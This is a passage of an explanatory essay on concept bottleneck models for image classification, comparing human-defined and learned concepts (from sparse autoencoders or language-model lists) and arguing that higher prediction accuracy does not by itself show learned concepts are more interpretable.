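# Are learned concepts that improve prediction accuracy more interpretable than human-defined ones?

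## What are learned and human-defined concepts, and what makes a concept interpretable?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as the species of a bird. Most modern classifiers are neural networks that compute the label directly from the pixels, using many internal numbers that mean nothing to a reader. Researchers call these black-box models. Concept-based models add a stage that people can, at least in principle, inspect. They first score the picture for properties called concepts, such as "striped chest" or "curved beak", and then predict the label from those scores.

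Human-defined concepts are ones that people choose and describe before training. Learned concepts are ones that an algorithm finds in the data or in a network's internal values, and people name them afterwards, if at all. Models with learned concepts sometimes predict better than models restricted to human-defined ones. Whether that makes the learned concepts more interpretable depends partly on how these models work and partly on which of several meanings of "interpretable" we use.

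### From picture to label

The standard design is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues set out in its current form in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). A concept encoder, g, turns an input x into one score per concept, and a label predictor, f, turns those scores into a label, so the whole prediction is f(g(x)). The scores are called a bottleneck because the predictor receives nothing else. Face and animal recognition systems already worked this way in 2009, but black-box networks later overtook them in accuracy. Koh and colleagues introduced a simple way to convert an ordinary network into a CBM, by resizing one of its layers to have one unit per concept and penalising each unit during training for disagreeing with its concept label.

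Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built a CBM small enough to follow by hand. It tells two similar sparrows, Le Conte's and Savannah, apart by six concepts: warm-coloured eyebrow, warm-coloured chest, plain sides, crested head, white throat and striped chest. Suppose it is given a photograph of a Savannah sparrow with a striped chest and a warm-coloured eyebrow. The concept encoder scores all six concepts but wrongly marks the striped chest as absent. The label predictor multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results and picks a species from the total. With invented numbers, a striped chest adds 3 points for Savannah, a warm-coloured eyebrow takes 2 away, and any total above zero means Savannah. Because the encoder missed the stripes, the total is −2 instead of 1, and the model labels the bird Le Conte's.

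A person who sees the stripes in the same photograph can switch "striped chest" on. The predictor then runs again on the corrected list, the total rises to +1, and the label changes to Savannah. This correction is called an intervention, and it needs no retraining. It changes a number inside the model, and Koh and colleagues stress that it does not show what causes what in the world. For instance, swelling might help a model grade arthritis without causing the disease.

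Developers can train the two parts in three ways. In independent training, the encoder trains on pictures with concept labels, and the predictor trains separately on the true concept values. In sequential training, the encoder trains first, and the predictor then trains on the encoder's scores. In joint training, both train at once to minimise a weighted sum of label error and concept error, so reducing label error can change the concept scores.

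On a task with 200 bird species, Koh and colleagues measured a species error of about 24% for independent and sequential training and 20% for joint training, against 17.5% for a comparable black-box model. They also trained models to grade arthritis from knee x-rays on a four-level scale, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs. Correcting two of these concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. But when they trained a joint model with very little weight on the concepts, replacing its concept scores with the true values made its predictions slightly worse, because its predictor had come to rely on scores that no longer matched the clinical terms.

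### Where the concepts come from

*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 works. It sorts the sources of concepts by whether a method starts with a meaning and learns to detect it in pictures, or starts with a recurring pattern and then looks for a meaning.

Human annotation is the clearest example of defining concepts before a model learns them. Experts or paid workers agree on a list of concepts and mark which ones each image shows, as radiologists did for the knee x-rays. Annotation is slow and expensive, and for many tasks nobody knows in advance which concepts a complete list would include.

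Having a language model write the list of concepts avoids most of that labour. In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write candidate concepts for each class. They then scored every picture against every concept with CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as vectors in one shared space, where the product of two vectors measures how well a picture and a phrase match. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023) instead used CLIP's scores as a training signal, so that each unit of the bottleneck learned to track the score for one phrase. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) prompts GPT-4 for the most important features for recognising a class and for the things most commonly seen around it, then filters out phrases that are longer than 30 characters, too close to a class name,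 or a poor match for nearly every picture in the dataset. Such lists form a separate category because they start from words, as human-defined concepts do, but no person chose the words or labelled the pictures. Some of the concepts may also describe what is commonly seen around a bird, for example, rather than the bird itself.

The methods in the remaining sources learn concepts from a network's activations, the internal numbers it computes for a given picture. Clustering methods cut pictures into segments and group those with similar activations, and each group becomes a concept. Factorisation methods describe each set of activations as a weighted sum of a limited number of recurring patterns, and each pattern becomes a concept. Fel and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that these are versions of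 one problem, which they call dictionary learning. The versions differ in how many patterns may describe one input. K-means clustering allows exactly one, and principal component analysis mixes nearly all of them. Non-negative matrix factorisation, in which patterns can add but never cancel, falls in between. Fel and colleagues point to earlier work in which non-negative matrix factorisation gave particularly interpretable concepts, even though it reproduced the activations less exactly than principal component analysis did.

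A sparse autoencoder (SAE) belongs to the same family and has become a common choice. It is a small network that learns to reproduce its input by a detour. Its encoder turns a vector of activations, a, into a list of feature strengths, u, which is usually much longer than a. A penalty on the sum of the strengths pushes most of them to zero, so that only a few features are active for any one picture; this is the sparsity. The decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up one fixed vector per active feature, each multiplied by its strength. With the decoder's vectors as the columns of a matrix D, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

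‖a − Du‖² + β · (sum of the strengths in u)

The first term measures how much the rebuilt activations differ from the originals, and β sets the weight of the sparsity term. Neither term depends on labels, words or a reader.

Learned features are named afterwards, by a separate procedure. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on CLIP's activations and gave each feature the phrase, from a large vocabulary, whose CLIP vector was closest in direction to the feature's decoder vector. They then trained linear label predictors on the named features. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), a vision-language model describes the images that activate a feature most strongly, and a language model condenses the descriptions into candidate names. *Concepts from Representations* also gives a reason to prefer learned concepts, which is that a list written without regard to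 the data or the network can miss variation in the data or include distinctions the network cannot make. This is a serious argument that learned concepts fit the data and the network better, but it leaves open whether a feature and its name refer to the same thing.

### The CUB bird dataset

Much of the evidence about concepts comes from a single collection of photographs, usually called CUB. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, by Wah, Branson and colleagues, describes how they gathered 11,788 pictures of 200 bird species from the photo site Flickr. They took 312 yes-or-no attributes, in 28 groups, from an online tool for identifying birds. Workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then annotated every picture with these attributes. Most attributes concern the colour, pattern or shape of one body part, and 15 of them are for belly colour alone.

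Studies of CBMs rarely use all 312 attributes. Because the annotations are noisy, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they labeled all crows as having black wings. They then kept the 112 attributes present in at least ten species, and later work has often used the same set. After the vote, every training picture of a species has the same concept labels, so the labels describe the species and only indirectly the individual bird in the photograph.

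Caltech, which distributes the dataset, warns that some of the pictures also appear in ImageNet, which many image networks are first trained on. A network may therefore have trained on some of the pictures later used to test it, which also complicates comparisons of accuracy.

### What "interpretable" covers

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) called a system interpretable to the extent that it can explain itself in terms people can understand. They added that there was little consensus on what interpretability is or how to measure it, and that much of the field relied on researchers recognizing it when they saw it. They proposed three kinds of test: experts doing their real work with the model, ordinary people doing a simplified task, and numerical measures used as proxies, without people. These proxies are only as good as the earlier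 human evidence for them. In their view, a gain in accuracy is a suitable result to report for a kind of model that experiments with people have already shown to be interpretable, but it cannot replace those experiments.

Interpretability includes more than one property. One is legibility, which is how well people can recognise what a concept picks out and tell when it applies. A researcher can test legibility by showing people the pictures that score highest on a concept, asking what they have in common, and then asking which new pictures belong with them. "Striped chest" should score well on this test, at least when the chest is visible. An SAE feature that responds to a mixture of plumage, twigs and lighting might score badly and still help distinguish species.

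Faithfulness is the degree to which a concept's score tracks what its name describes and the explanation shows what drove the prediction. A concept can have a clear name even if its score measures something else. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) studies concept layers added to already trained networks. It defines the mapping from activations to concepts as faithful if the mapping minimizes the expected error on the true concepts, a definition that does not involve the label.

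The usual check is concept accuracy, the share of concept scores that agree with the concept labels, but it can make a model look better than it is. In the reduced CUB set, a typical concept is absent about nine times as often as it is present, so a model that marked every concept as absent would be right roughly 90% of the time. *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) therefore measures precision, the share of concepts marked as present that really are present. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the visual evidence for a concept falls inside the body part the concept names, and reports models with high concept accuracy whose evidence lay largely elsewhere. Concept scores can also have leakage, which means they carry information about the class label that isn't part of what the concepts mean.

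The other half of faithfulness is whether the explanation shows what drove the prediction. To test this, researchers can remove the concepts that the explanation ranks as most important and measure how quickly accuracy falls, as in *FACE* (2025). If accuracy barely falls, those concepts were not what drove the prediction.

Brevity is another measure of interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the units of an explanation cognitive chunks and ask how many a person can handle. Bogani and colleagues kept their sparrow model to six concepts for this reason, whereas CBMs built on models like CLIP typically consider thousands, according to Panousis and Marcos. Brevity is probably popular as a measure partly because concepts are easy to count, but the count doesn't show whether they are correct.

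The last two properties concern what people can do with an explanation. One is whether a person who sees the input and the explanation can predict the model's output, even when that output is wrong. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this forward simulation, and they pair it with a harder task in which the person has to say what would need to change for the model to give a different answer. The other is whether a person can make useful corrections. Most tests of interventions, including the one by Koh and colleagues, use stored correct values instead of people, so they show how a model responds when every correction is right.

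Real helpers are less predictable. Bogani and colleagues ran two studies with a total of 705 participants, one on the two sparrows and one on telling fraudulent emails from legitimate ones by concepts such as "time pressure". In both, participants changed wrong concept values more often than right ones, so they could spot many of the errors. With the sparrows, they classified 88% of items correctly when they had intervened and 79% when they had not, though the gap may partly reflect which birds they chose to work on, since they decided for themselves when to intervene. With the emails, the figures were 82% and 83%, so being able to find wrong concept values did not guarantee that correcting them would improve classification. About a third of the participants who could intervene never did.

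*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) notes that the field still lacks a measurable definition of interpretability that holds across tasks and relies on three proxies: label accuracy, concept accuracy, and whether correct interventions improve predictions. Panousis and Marcos combine sparsity, precision and label accuracy into one score, which tracked people's trust in a model more closely than the standard metrics did. But including label accuracy makes the score awkward for comparing learned with human-defined concepts, since a more accurate model can score higher without any of its concepts becoming clearer.

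A more basic difficulty with the comparison is that only human-defined concepts come with labels, which researchers can use to count how often the model gets a concept right. Alshami and colleagues therefore use different sets of measures for the two kinds of concept. For learned concepts they check, for example, whether the image regions that activate a concept resemble one another, although people may be unable to say what those regions have in common. A learned concept might well give shorter explanations than a human-defined one, be harder to recognise, and make no difference to whether people can correct the model. Whether it is more interpretable would then depend on which of these properties is being considered.

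## How does the argument from higher accuracy to better concepts run?

The argument has five steps:

1. On the same task, a model that uses a learned set of concepts predicts the label more accurately than a model restricted to a human-defined set.
2. The learned set therefore captures distinctions that the human-defined set misses.
3. A set that captures more of the relevant distinctions is a better set of concepts.
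4. Better concepts are more interpretable.
5. The learned set is therefore more interpretable than the human-defined one.

The word "better" changes meaning between steps 3 and 4. Step 3 is true if "better" concepts are those that carry more information about the label. Step 4 is plausible if they are those that people can recognise and use more easily. If we keep the first meaning throughout, step 4 assumes that concepts become more interpretable as they carry more information about the label, which is what the argument was meant to establish. If we keep the second, step 3 has no support, because nothing in the first two steps concerns people.

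Researchers defend several of these steps, though usually not all of them together. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close to defending them all, with a CBM whose concepts come from a trained network's own activations. In MIT's *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* (2026), De Santis says that because the method "uses better concepts, it can lead to higher accuracy" and can ultimately make black-box models more accountable. This reasoning goes from better concepts to higher accuracy, which is the reverse of the argument above. De Santis also acknowledges that black-box models still predict better than the new method, and people don't generally treat that higher accuracy as evidence that black boxes are easier to interpret.

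### What a human-defined set leaves out

The claim that human-defined concept sets are incomplete is the easiest to defend. Espinosa Zarlenga regards incomplete sets as normal. For instance, a list of concepts for classifying animals will do badly on reptiles if it lacks "scales". De Santis and colleagues add that some concepts chosen in advance predict the label poorly.

Information theory gives an exact way to express this. Let X be the input, Y the label and C the values of all the concepts in the set. The set is incomplete when

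I(Y; X | C) > 0

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information. It measures, in bits, how much more we could learn about the label from the picture once we know the value of every concept. If it is zero, the concepts contain all the picture's information about the label, and the set is complete. If it is above zero, some pictures have the same concept values but differ in ways that would help us predict their labels.

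However, lower accuracy doesn't prove that a set of concepts is incomplete. The formula uses the true concept values, while a model uses its own scores, which may be wrong. The concept labels in the reduced CUB set describe whole species, so they identify each species exactly unless two species have identical lists. Yet Koh and colleagues' CBMs misclassified at least a fifth of the birds. If the lists are all different, those errors came from scoring the concepts or combining the scores, and a longer list of concepts would not necessarily have helped.

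Espinosa Zarlenga points out that models with concepts from language models or sparse autoencoders also tend to predict less accurately than black-box networks. This suggests that their concept sets, like human-defined ones, are incomplete.

### Why a poor predictor is a poor guide

Probably the best reason to connect prediction with understanding comes from statistics. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) criticised statisticians who fitted a simple equation to their data and drew conclusions from its coefficients without checking how well it predicted. He argued that such conclusions are about the equation, and may be wrong about nature if the equation is a poor model of it.

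One of Breiman's examples used records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Predicting that everyone survives gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of the variables, reduced this to 17.4%, and its coefficients suggested that variables 7 and 11 mattered most. But a regression using only those two had an error rate of 22.9%, worse than predicting that everyone survives. Breiman then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its error rate was 12.3%, and variables 12 and 17 stood out as important in it. A forest using either of these alone had an error rate of 14.3%, so the more accurate model had also given better information about which variables mattered.

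Accuracy matters when choosing concepts. If a CBM uses clear concepts but often predicts the wrong species, its explanations may be easy to follow but reveal little about how the species differ.

Breiman did not conclude that accurate models are more interpretable. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He thought the goal was accurate information, and interpretability was only one way to get it. People had also chosen and recorded his forest's variables beforehand, an advantage that learned concepts lack. To find out which variables mattered, he shuffled the values of one at a time and measured how much the error rose. The same procedure could rank learned concepts by importance, but it wouldn't show what they were.

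In a reply printed with Breiman's paper, the statistician D. R. Cox wanted the main parameters of a model to have clear individual interpretations and, as a separate requirement, wanted the model to fit the data adequately. He did not accept predictive success as the primary basis for choosing a model.

Breiman also pointed out that different models can be about equally accurate but explain the data differently, so an accurate model may not give the only explanation. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and many of the resulting regressions may have almost the same error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points, he found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021)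 connects the effect to later work on machine learning, where researchers call it underspecification.

Breiman suggested combining many such models into one, which can improve accuracy and make the result more stable. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) objects that the same problem may remain, since many different combinations may fit the data equally well. High accuracy therefore rules out bad predictors but can leave many different models to choose from.

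### Concepts taken from the model itself

Another defence of learned concepts is that they describe the model, whether or not they also describe birds well. Andreas Hotho, a data scientist at the University of Würzburg who was not involved in De Santis's research, told MIT that concepts derived from a model's internal mechanisms could lead to explanations "more faithful to the model". Suppose a network separates two sparrows by a combination of posture and bill shape that has no English name. An explanation that mentions only "striped chest" would be easy to read but would misdescribe what the network does.

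I think this is the strongest reason to prefer learned concepts, but it depends on where the concepts come from, and the new model's accuracy adds little to it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) explains that a second model can give almost the same predictions as the first while using completely different features, so matching predictions are not enough to show which features the first model uses. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simpler model to explain its scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race as well. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

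De Santis and colleagues call a feature's name "only a hypothesis", even when the feature comes directly from the network. So they train new concept detectors on pictures that a language model has labelled using that name. This should bring each concept closer to its name, but may move it away from the network's original feature.

### Eight species and three traits

An invented example shows how a learned set can gain accuracy without being legible. Suppose three yes-or-no traits determine which of eight equally common species a bird belongs to: a red crown (r), a black bill (b) and a zigzag band across the chest (z). Each trait is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The last three columns of the table contain sums of two traits.

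| Species | r | b | z | r+b | b+z | r+z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

People have thought of the crown and the bill but not the chest band, so the human-defined set is {r, b}. Each combination of these traits fits two species, so the best possible accuracy is 50%. Telling the two species apart takes one more yes-or-no question, so I(Y; X | C) is 1 bit. If an algorithm discovers the chest band, z, the set becomes {r, b, z}, accuracy rises to 100% and I(Y; X | C) falls to zero. The argument's conclusion is reasonable in this case because the new set predicts better and each concept is still a single visible trait.

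But the algorithm might instead learn {r+b, b+z, r+z}. No two species have the same three sums, so accuracy is again 100%. We can also recover the original traits from the sums. For example, (r+b) + (r+z) − (b+z) = 2r. A label predictor that multiplies scores by weights can therefore replace a weight of 2 on r with weights of 1 on r+b, 1 on r+z and −1 on b+z without changing its predictions.

The sums are much harder for a person to use. Four of the eight species score 1 on r+b, two because they have a red crown and two because they have a black bill. Someone who looked only at the highest-scoring pictures would see both traits and might name the concept "red crown and black bill", which is wrong for all four of those species. The sums also make the model's mistakes harder to correct. If the model overlooks the chest band, a person has to change two sums instead of one score in {r, b, z},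 and changing only one sum produces a combination that fits no species.

Both learned sets beat the human-defined set by 50 percentage points, so we can't tell from the gain which of them the algorithm found. More generally, any reversible recoding of the concepts leaves I(Y; X | C) unchanged.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, defines two terms that help describe what has gone wrong. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time, and decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A model with three sums is probably simulatable, but it isn't decomposable because the sums have no intuitive explanation. Lipton notes that decomposability excludes some models with heavily engineered or anonymous features. He also asks anyone who makes a claim about interpretability to choose a specific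 definition first.

Real algorithms may not mix traits arbitrarily. A sparse autoencoder, for example, might well learn the single traits rather than the sums, because on average 1.5 single traits are active for a bird, compared with 2.25 sums. The concepts would then be interpretable because of the sparsity penalty rather than the accuracy, which is the same either way.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, treated the two goals separately when they designed a method for discovering concepts. They defined completeness as a score based on accuracy:

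completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the original model − chance)

"Accuracy from the concepts" is the best accuracy achievable from the concept scores using the original model's final layers. If the original model identifies all eight species correctly, {r, b} scores (0.5 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.125), or about 0.43. The single traits and the sums both score 1. Yeh and colleagues added another term to the training objective to make the concepts readable. It rewards concepts for being close to the image patches most like them and penalises concepts for resembling each other.

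They also showed that, under very strict assumptions, principal component analysis maximises a score closely related to completeness, but they considered its components too hard to interpret. Clear concepts can also score poorly. In another of their examples, the label depends on whether the number of concepts present is odd, so leaving out one concept reduces accuracy to chance and completeness to zero, even if the remaining concepts are perfectly clear and correct.

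Yeh and colleagues also asked twenty people to examine patches from artificial images in which five shapes determined the labels, and to name the shape each discovered concept stood for. Participants identified all five shapes with the new method and 3.9 on average with principal component analysis. The new method also had the highest completeness, which seems to favour the argument. But Yeh and colleagues had trained it for both completeness and readability, and they did not show participants a version trained for completeness alone, so we can't tell which of the two made the shapes recognisable.

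Yeh and colleagues' results on film reviews are less favourable. Four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97, and the concept that contributed most had "not", "make", "too" and "even" among its most frequent words. A concept with the much clearer words "worst", "awful" and "waste" contributed slightly less. They suspect that the vaguer concept was better at detecting mildly negative reviews.

### Accuracy as evidence

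A more modest version of the argument says only that a gain in accuracy makes legibility more likely. Whether it does depends on how often legible and illegible sets produce such gains:

odds of legibility after a gain = odds before × P(gain | legible) / P(gain | illegible)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all learned concept sets are legible. If 80% of the legible sets and 60% of the illegible ones predict more accurately than the human-defined set, then a learned set that does so has a 57% chance of being legible, up from 50%. If the rate is 60% for both groups, the chance stays at 50%. If the rate is 60% for legible sets and 80% for illegible ones, the chance falls to 43%.

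We have some reason to expect legible concept sets to predict better. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, especially for structured data whose features are already meaningful. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. The team made larger improvements when it could read the models and so find and correct mistakes in the data. Developers who can read their models' concepts might improve them in the same way. But legibility would then lead to higher accuracy, rather than the reverse, and only if people read the concepts.

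Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives a more theoretical reason for optimism. When outcomes are noisy, many different models perform about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. She limits this argument to noisy problems and excludes computer vision, where a picture of a chair always has the label "chair". The argument may therefore apply less to the images on which researchers usually test concepts. Where it does apply, an accurate and readable model probably exists, but an algorithm optimized only for accuracy may find a different one. Equally accurate models can differ greatly. In her comparison, COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, while a published list of three rules has a similar error rate using only age, sex and past offences.

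Other considerations favour illegible sets. An algorithm free to use any concepts can still choose legible ones, so restricting it to those can never raise its best possible accuracy. Lipton cites earlier work in which linear models could approach the accuracy of recurrent neural networks only by using features that made them less decomposable. In one of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments, a CBM with 22 bird concepts was 48% accurate, and a model with the same 22 concepts plus 500 unlabelled units was 73% accurate. Both predicted the named concepts about equally well, so accuracy rose without any improvement in the concepts people could read. De Santis and colleagues cite work reporting that even random words in place of concepts can give similar accuracy.

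Lipton also observes that people ask for interpretability when accuracy fails to cover something they care about. He describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The prediction fit the data because those patients had received more aggressive treatment, but using the model to decide who needed treatment could have put them in danger. A doctor can spot this problem because "asthma" refers to one familiar condition. A model that used a mixture of asthma, age and blood pressure could have been just as accurate, but the problem would have been much harder to notice. Lipton still warns against giving up predictive power without a good reason.

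The comparison with human-defined concepts requires even stronger evidence, because people choose those concepts from words they already understand. Suppose that 90% of human-defined sets are legible but only 50% of learned sets are. Legible learned sets would then have to improve accuracy nine times as often as illegible ones for a gain to make a learned set as likely to be legible as a human-defined one. To estimate the real ratio, researchers would need to test many learned sets with people, sort them by legibility, and measure what share of each group predicts better than the human-defined set.

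## How much more accurate are models that use learned concepts?

In 2020, Koh and colleagues compared CBMs that used human-defined concepts with black-box models and found a small gap in accuracy. The CBMs lost no accuracy on the knee x-rays, where their typical error was 0.42 to 0.44 of a grade and the black-box model's was 0.44. On CUB, the best CBM identified 80.1% of the birds and the black-box model 82.5%. Another black-box model, which learned to predict the 112 concepts as a side task but didn't have to base its species prediction on them, reached 83.8%. So the concept labels seem to have helped the network, and the small loss probably came from forcing every prediction through 112 scores.

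A set of learned concepts that only matched the black-box model would have been 2.4 percentage points more accurate than those human-defined concepts. Later papers report gains several times as large, partly because their baselines are much weaker.

### Human-defined concepts against selected phrases

In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared human-defined concepts on CUB with concepts selected by an algorithm. They collected a large pool of phrases by asking GPT-3 which visual features distinguish each species. To choose, say, 32 of these, they trained 32 vectors in CLIP's shared image-text space to help classify the pictures, with a penalty that kept the vectors close to the region where the phrases lie. They then took the phrase nearest to each vector, scored every picture against the chosen phrases with CLIP, and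 trained a linear label predictor on the scores. GPT-3 therefore wrote the concepts, and training only determined which ones were kept.

The human-defined concepts were CUB's 312 attributes. A linear predictor was 47.38% accurate when it used workers' yes-or-no labels for each picture, and 52.60% accurate when it used CLIP's scores for the same attributes. Replacing the attributes with 312 selected phrases, also scored by CLIP, raised accuracy to 65.17%. Of the total gain of 17.8 percentage points, 5.2 came from changing the scorer and 12.6 from changing the list. CLIP's scores may work better than the workers' labels because they are graded, while each label is one worker's yes or no.

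With fewer concepts, the differences are larger:

| Concepts | Scorer | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | 312 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-defined | Workers' labels, adjusted for their confidence | 7.15% | 9.78% | 43.37% |
| Human-defined | CLIP | 26.41% | 28.69% | 52.60% |
| Selected GPT-3 phrases | CLIP | 48.55% | 60.27% | 65.17% |

Sixteen selected phrases did slightly better than all 312 human-defined concepts with yes-or-no labels. The columns for 16 and 32 concepts are less fair than they look, because Yan and colleagues chose the two sets by different rules. They kept the human-defined concepts with the highest total confidence from the workers, which may favour traits that are easy to see and common to many species. For the other set, they kept the phrases from the GPT-3 pool that best separated the species.

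Accuracy depends heavily on the rule for selecting phrases. When they drew 32 phrases at random from the GPT-3 pool, accuracy was 40.58%. When they kept the phrases with the highest average CLIP score, which is perhaps the closest equivalent of the confidence rule, it was only 18.00%, compared with 28.69% for human-defined concepts. They report no result for learned selection from the 312 human-defined concepts, which would have shown how much of the gain came from selection alone.

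In a further test, Yan and colleagues built a pool of 440 concepts from ChatGPT's lists of body parts, colours and shapes, such as "red round wings". These resemble CUB's attributes, most of which also describe one body part. Learned selection of 32 concepts from this pool gave 47.46% accuracy, about 13 points less than learned selection from the free-form GPT-3 phrases. Many of the GPT-3 phrases contain more than one trait, so 32 of them can hold much more information than 32 single traits. One of the selected phrases is "male mallards have a green head, yellow beak and white neck ring", which comes close to naming the answer.

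The choice of CLIP model affected accuracy even more. With the same pool and procedure, 32 selected phrases gave 56% accuracy with an early version of CLIP and 83% with a much larger one. This 26-point difference is larger than the gain over human-defined concepts with 312 concepts.

### How far the human-defined baseline can move

The accuracy of a model that uses human-defined concepts depends on how those concepts are labeled and scored, so there is no single baseline for learned concepts to beat. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) kept the 112 concepts of the reduced CUB set fixed and changed the labels and the scorer. Classifiers given only the workers' labels for each picture reached at most 37.5%. A CBM trained on the same labels to score the concepts from pixels reached 58.2%, and a CBM trained on majority-vote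 labels reached 72.6%. Koh and colleagues reached 80.1% with the same 112 concepts and the same kind of vote, but a different network.

The workers' labels make a weak baseline because they describe what one person saw in one photograph. The legs may be out of view, or the worker may have made a mistake. Saralajew and colleagues found that these labels agree with the majority-vote labels for only about 82% of picture-concept pairs. Counting only the labels the workers were certain about raised agreement to just 84%, so guessing explains little of the disagreement.

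Yan and colleagues' 47.38% also relies on labels for individual pictures, so it belongs near the bottom of this range. Their 65.17% for 312 selected phrases is about 18 points higher, but still 15 points below the 80.1% that Koh and colleagues achieved with human-defined concepts. Their 83% with the much larger CLIP is slightly above Koh and colleagues' figure. These comparisons aren't fair either, since Koh and colleagues trained their whole network on birds and Yan and colleagues left CLIP unchanged. It is also unclear whether the higher figures for human-defined concepts reflect what the concepts mean or leakage. But it would clearly be wrong to conclude from Yan and colleagues' table that learned concepts are 18 points more accurate.

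### How Mechanistic CBM works

Mechanistic CBM (M-CBM), a method from De Santis and colleagues, is a stronger test of learned concepts because its concepts come from inside a network rather than from a language model's list. The method starts with a black-box classifier already trained for the task, then proceeds in four stages.

1. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild the classifier's activations from a few active features. For CUB the classifier has 512 activations per picture and the SAE has equally many features, of which fewer than eight are active for an average picture. De Santis and colleagues discard features that almost never activate, provided that this barely affects how well the classifier performs on the rebuilt activations.
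2. GPT-4.1, a language model that accepts images, names each remaining feature. It receives ten pictures that activate the feature strongly, with the responsible regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. It may not use the name of a class. De Santis and colleagues then merge features whose names mean nearly the same thing.
3. GPT-4.1 looks at up to 1,000 pictures per concept and marks whether the named concept is present. About half of these pictures activated the original feature. To save money, it marks 25 pictures at a time, arranged in a grid.
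4. A new layer learns to predict these marks from the classifier's activations, which stay fixed. A linear label predictor then learns to predict the class from the new layer's scores, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.

The SAE's features determine which concepts the model has and which pictures GPT-4.1 marks, but the new layer computes the scores, and the finished model no longer contains the SAE. The procedure produced 278 concepts for CUB, 73 for the skin-lesion dataset ISIC2018 and 2,648 for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of everyday objects and animals.

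### Counting the concepts behind a prediction

A model with thousands of concepts has an accuracy advantage that may have little to do with what the concepts mean. With enough concept scores, the label predictor can roughly reconstruct the network's original activations, even when the concepts are random words. De Santis and colleagues therefore compare models only when each uses about the same number of concepts per decision.

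An earlier measure, the number of effective concepts (NEC), counts the concepts with a non-zero weight for each class and averages over the classes. De Santis and colleagues object that capping the NEC limits the total vocabulary when there are few classes. With three classes and an NEC of 5, a model can use at most 15 concepts. A class such as "pineapple" may need some concepts for peeled fruit and others for fruit growing in a field, though any one picture needs only a few.

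Their replacement, the number of contributing concepts (NCC), looks at individual decisions. The contribution of concept k to class r in picture i is

u = |score of k in picture i × weight of k for class r|

To calculate the NCC, we sort the contributions from largest to smallest, count how many it takes to reach a set share of their total, and average this count over all pictures and classes. De Santis and colleagues set the share at 95%. Suppose five concepts contribute 5, 3, 1.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to a class. The total is 10, and the three largest add up to 9.5, so the count is 3. NEC would count all five. With a share of 100%, NCC would also count all five, and the two measures agree as long as no score is exactly zero.

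A low NCC gives short explanations but does not mean the model has few concepts. At an NCC of 5, M-CBM still used 271 of its 278 bird concepts for at least one class. The choice between NCC and NEC also affects accuracy a little. On CUB, M-CBM was 73.70% accurate at an NCC of 5 and 72.54% at an NEC of 5, and on ISIC2018 the difference was 3.4 points.

### Mechanistic CBM's results

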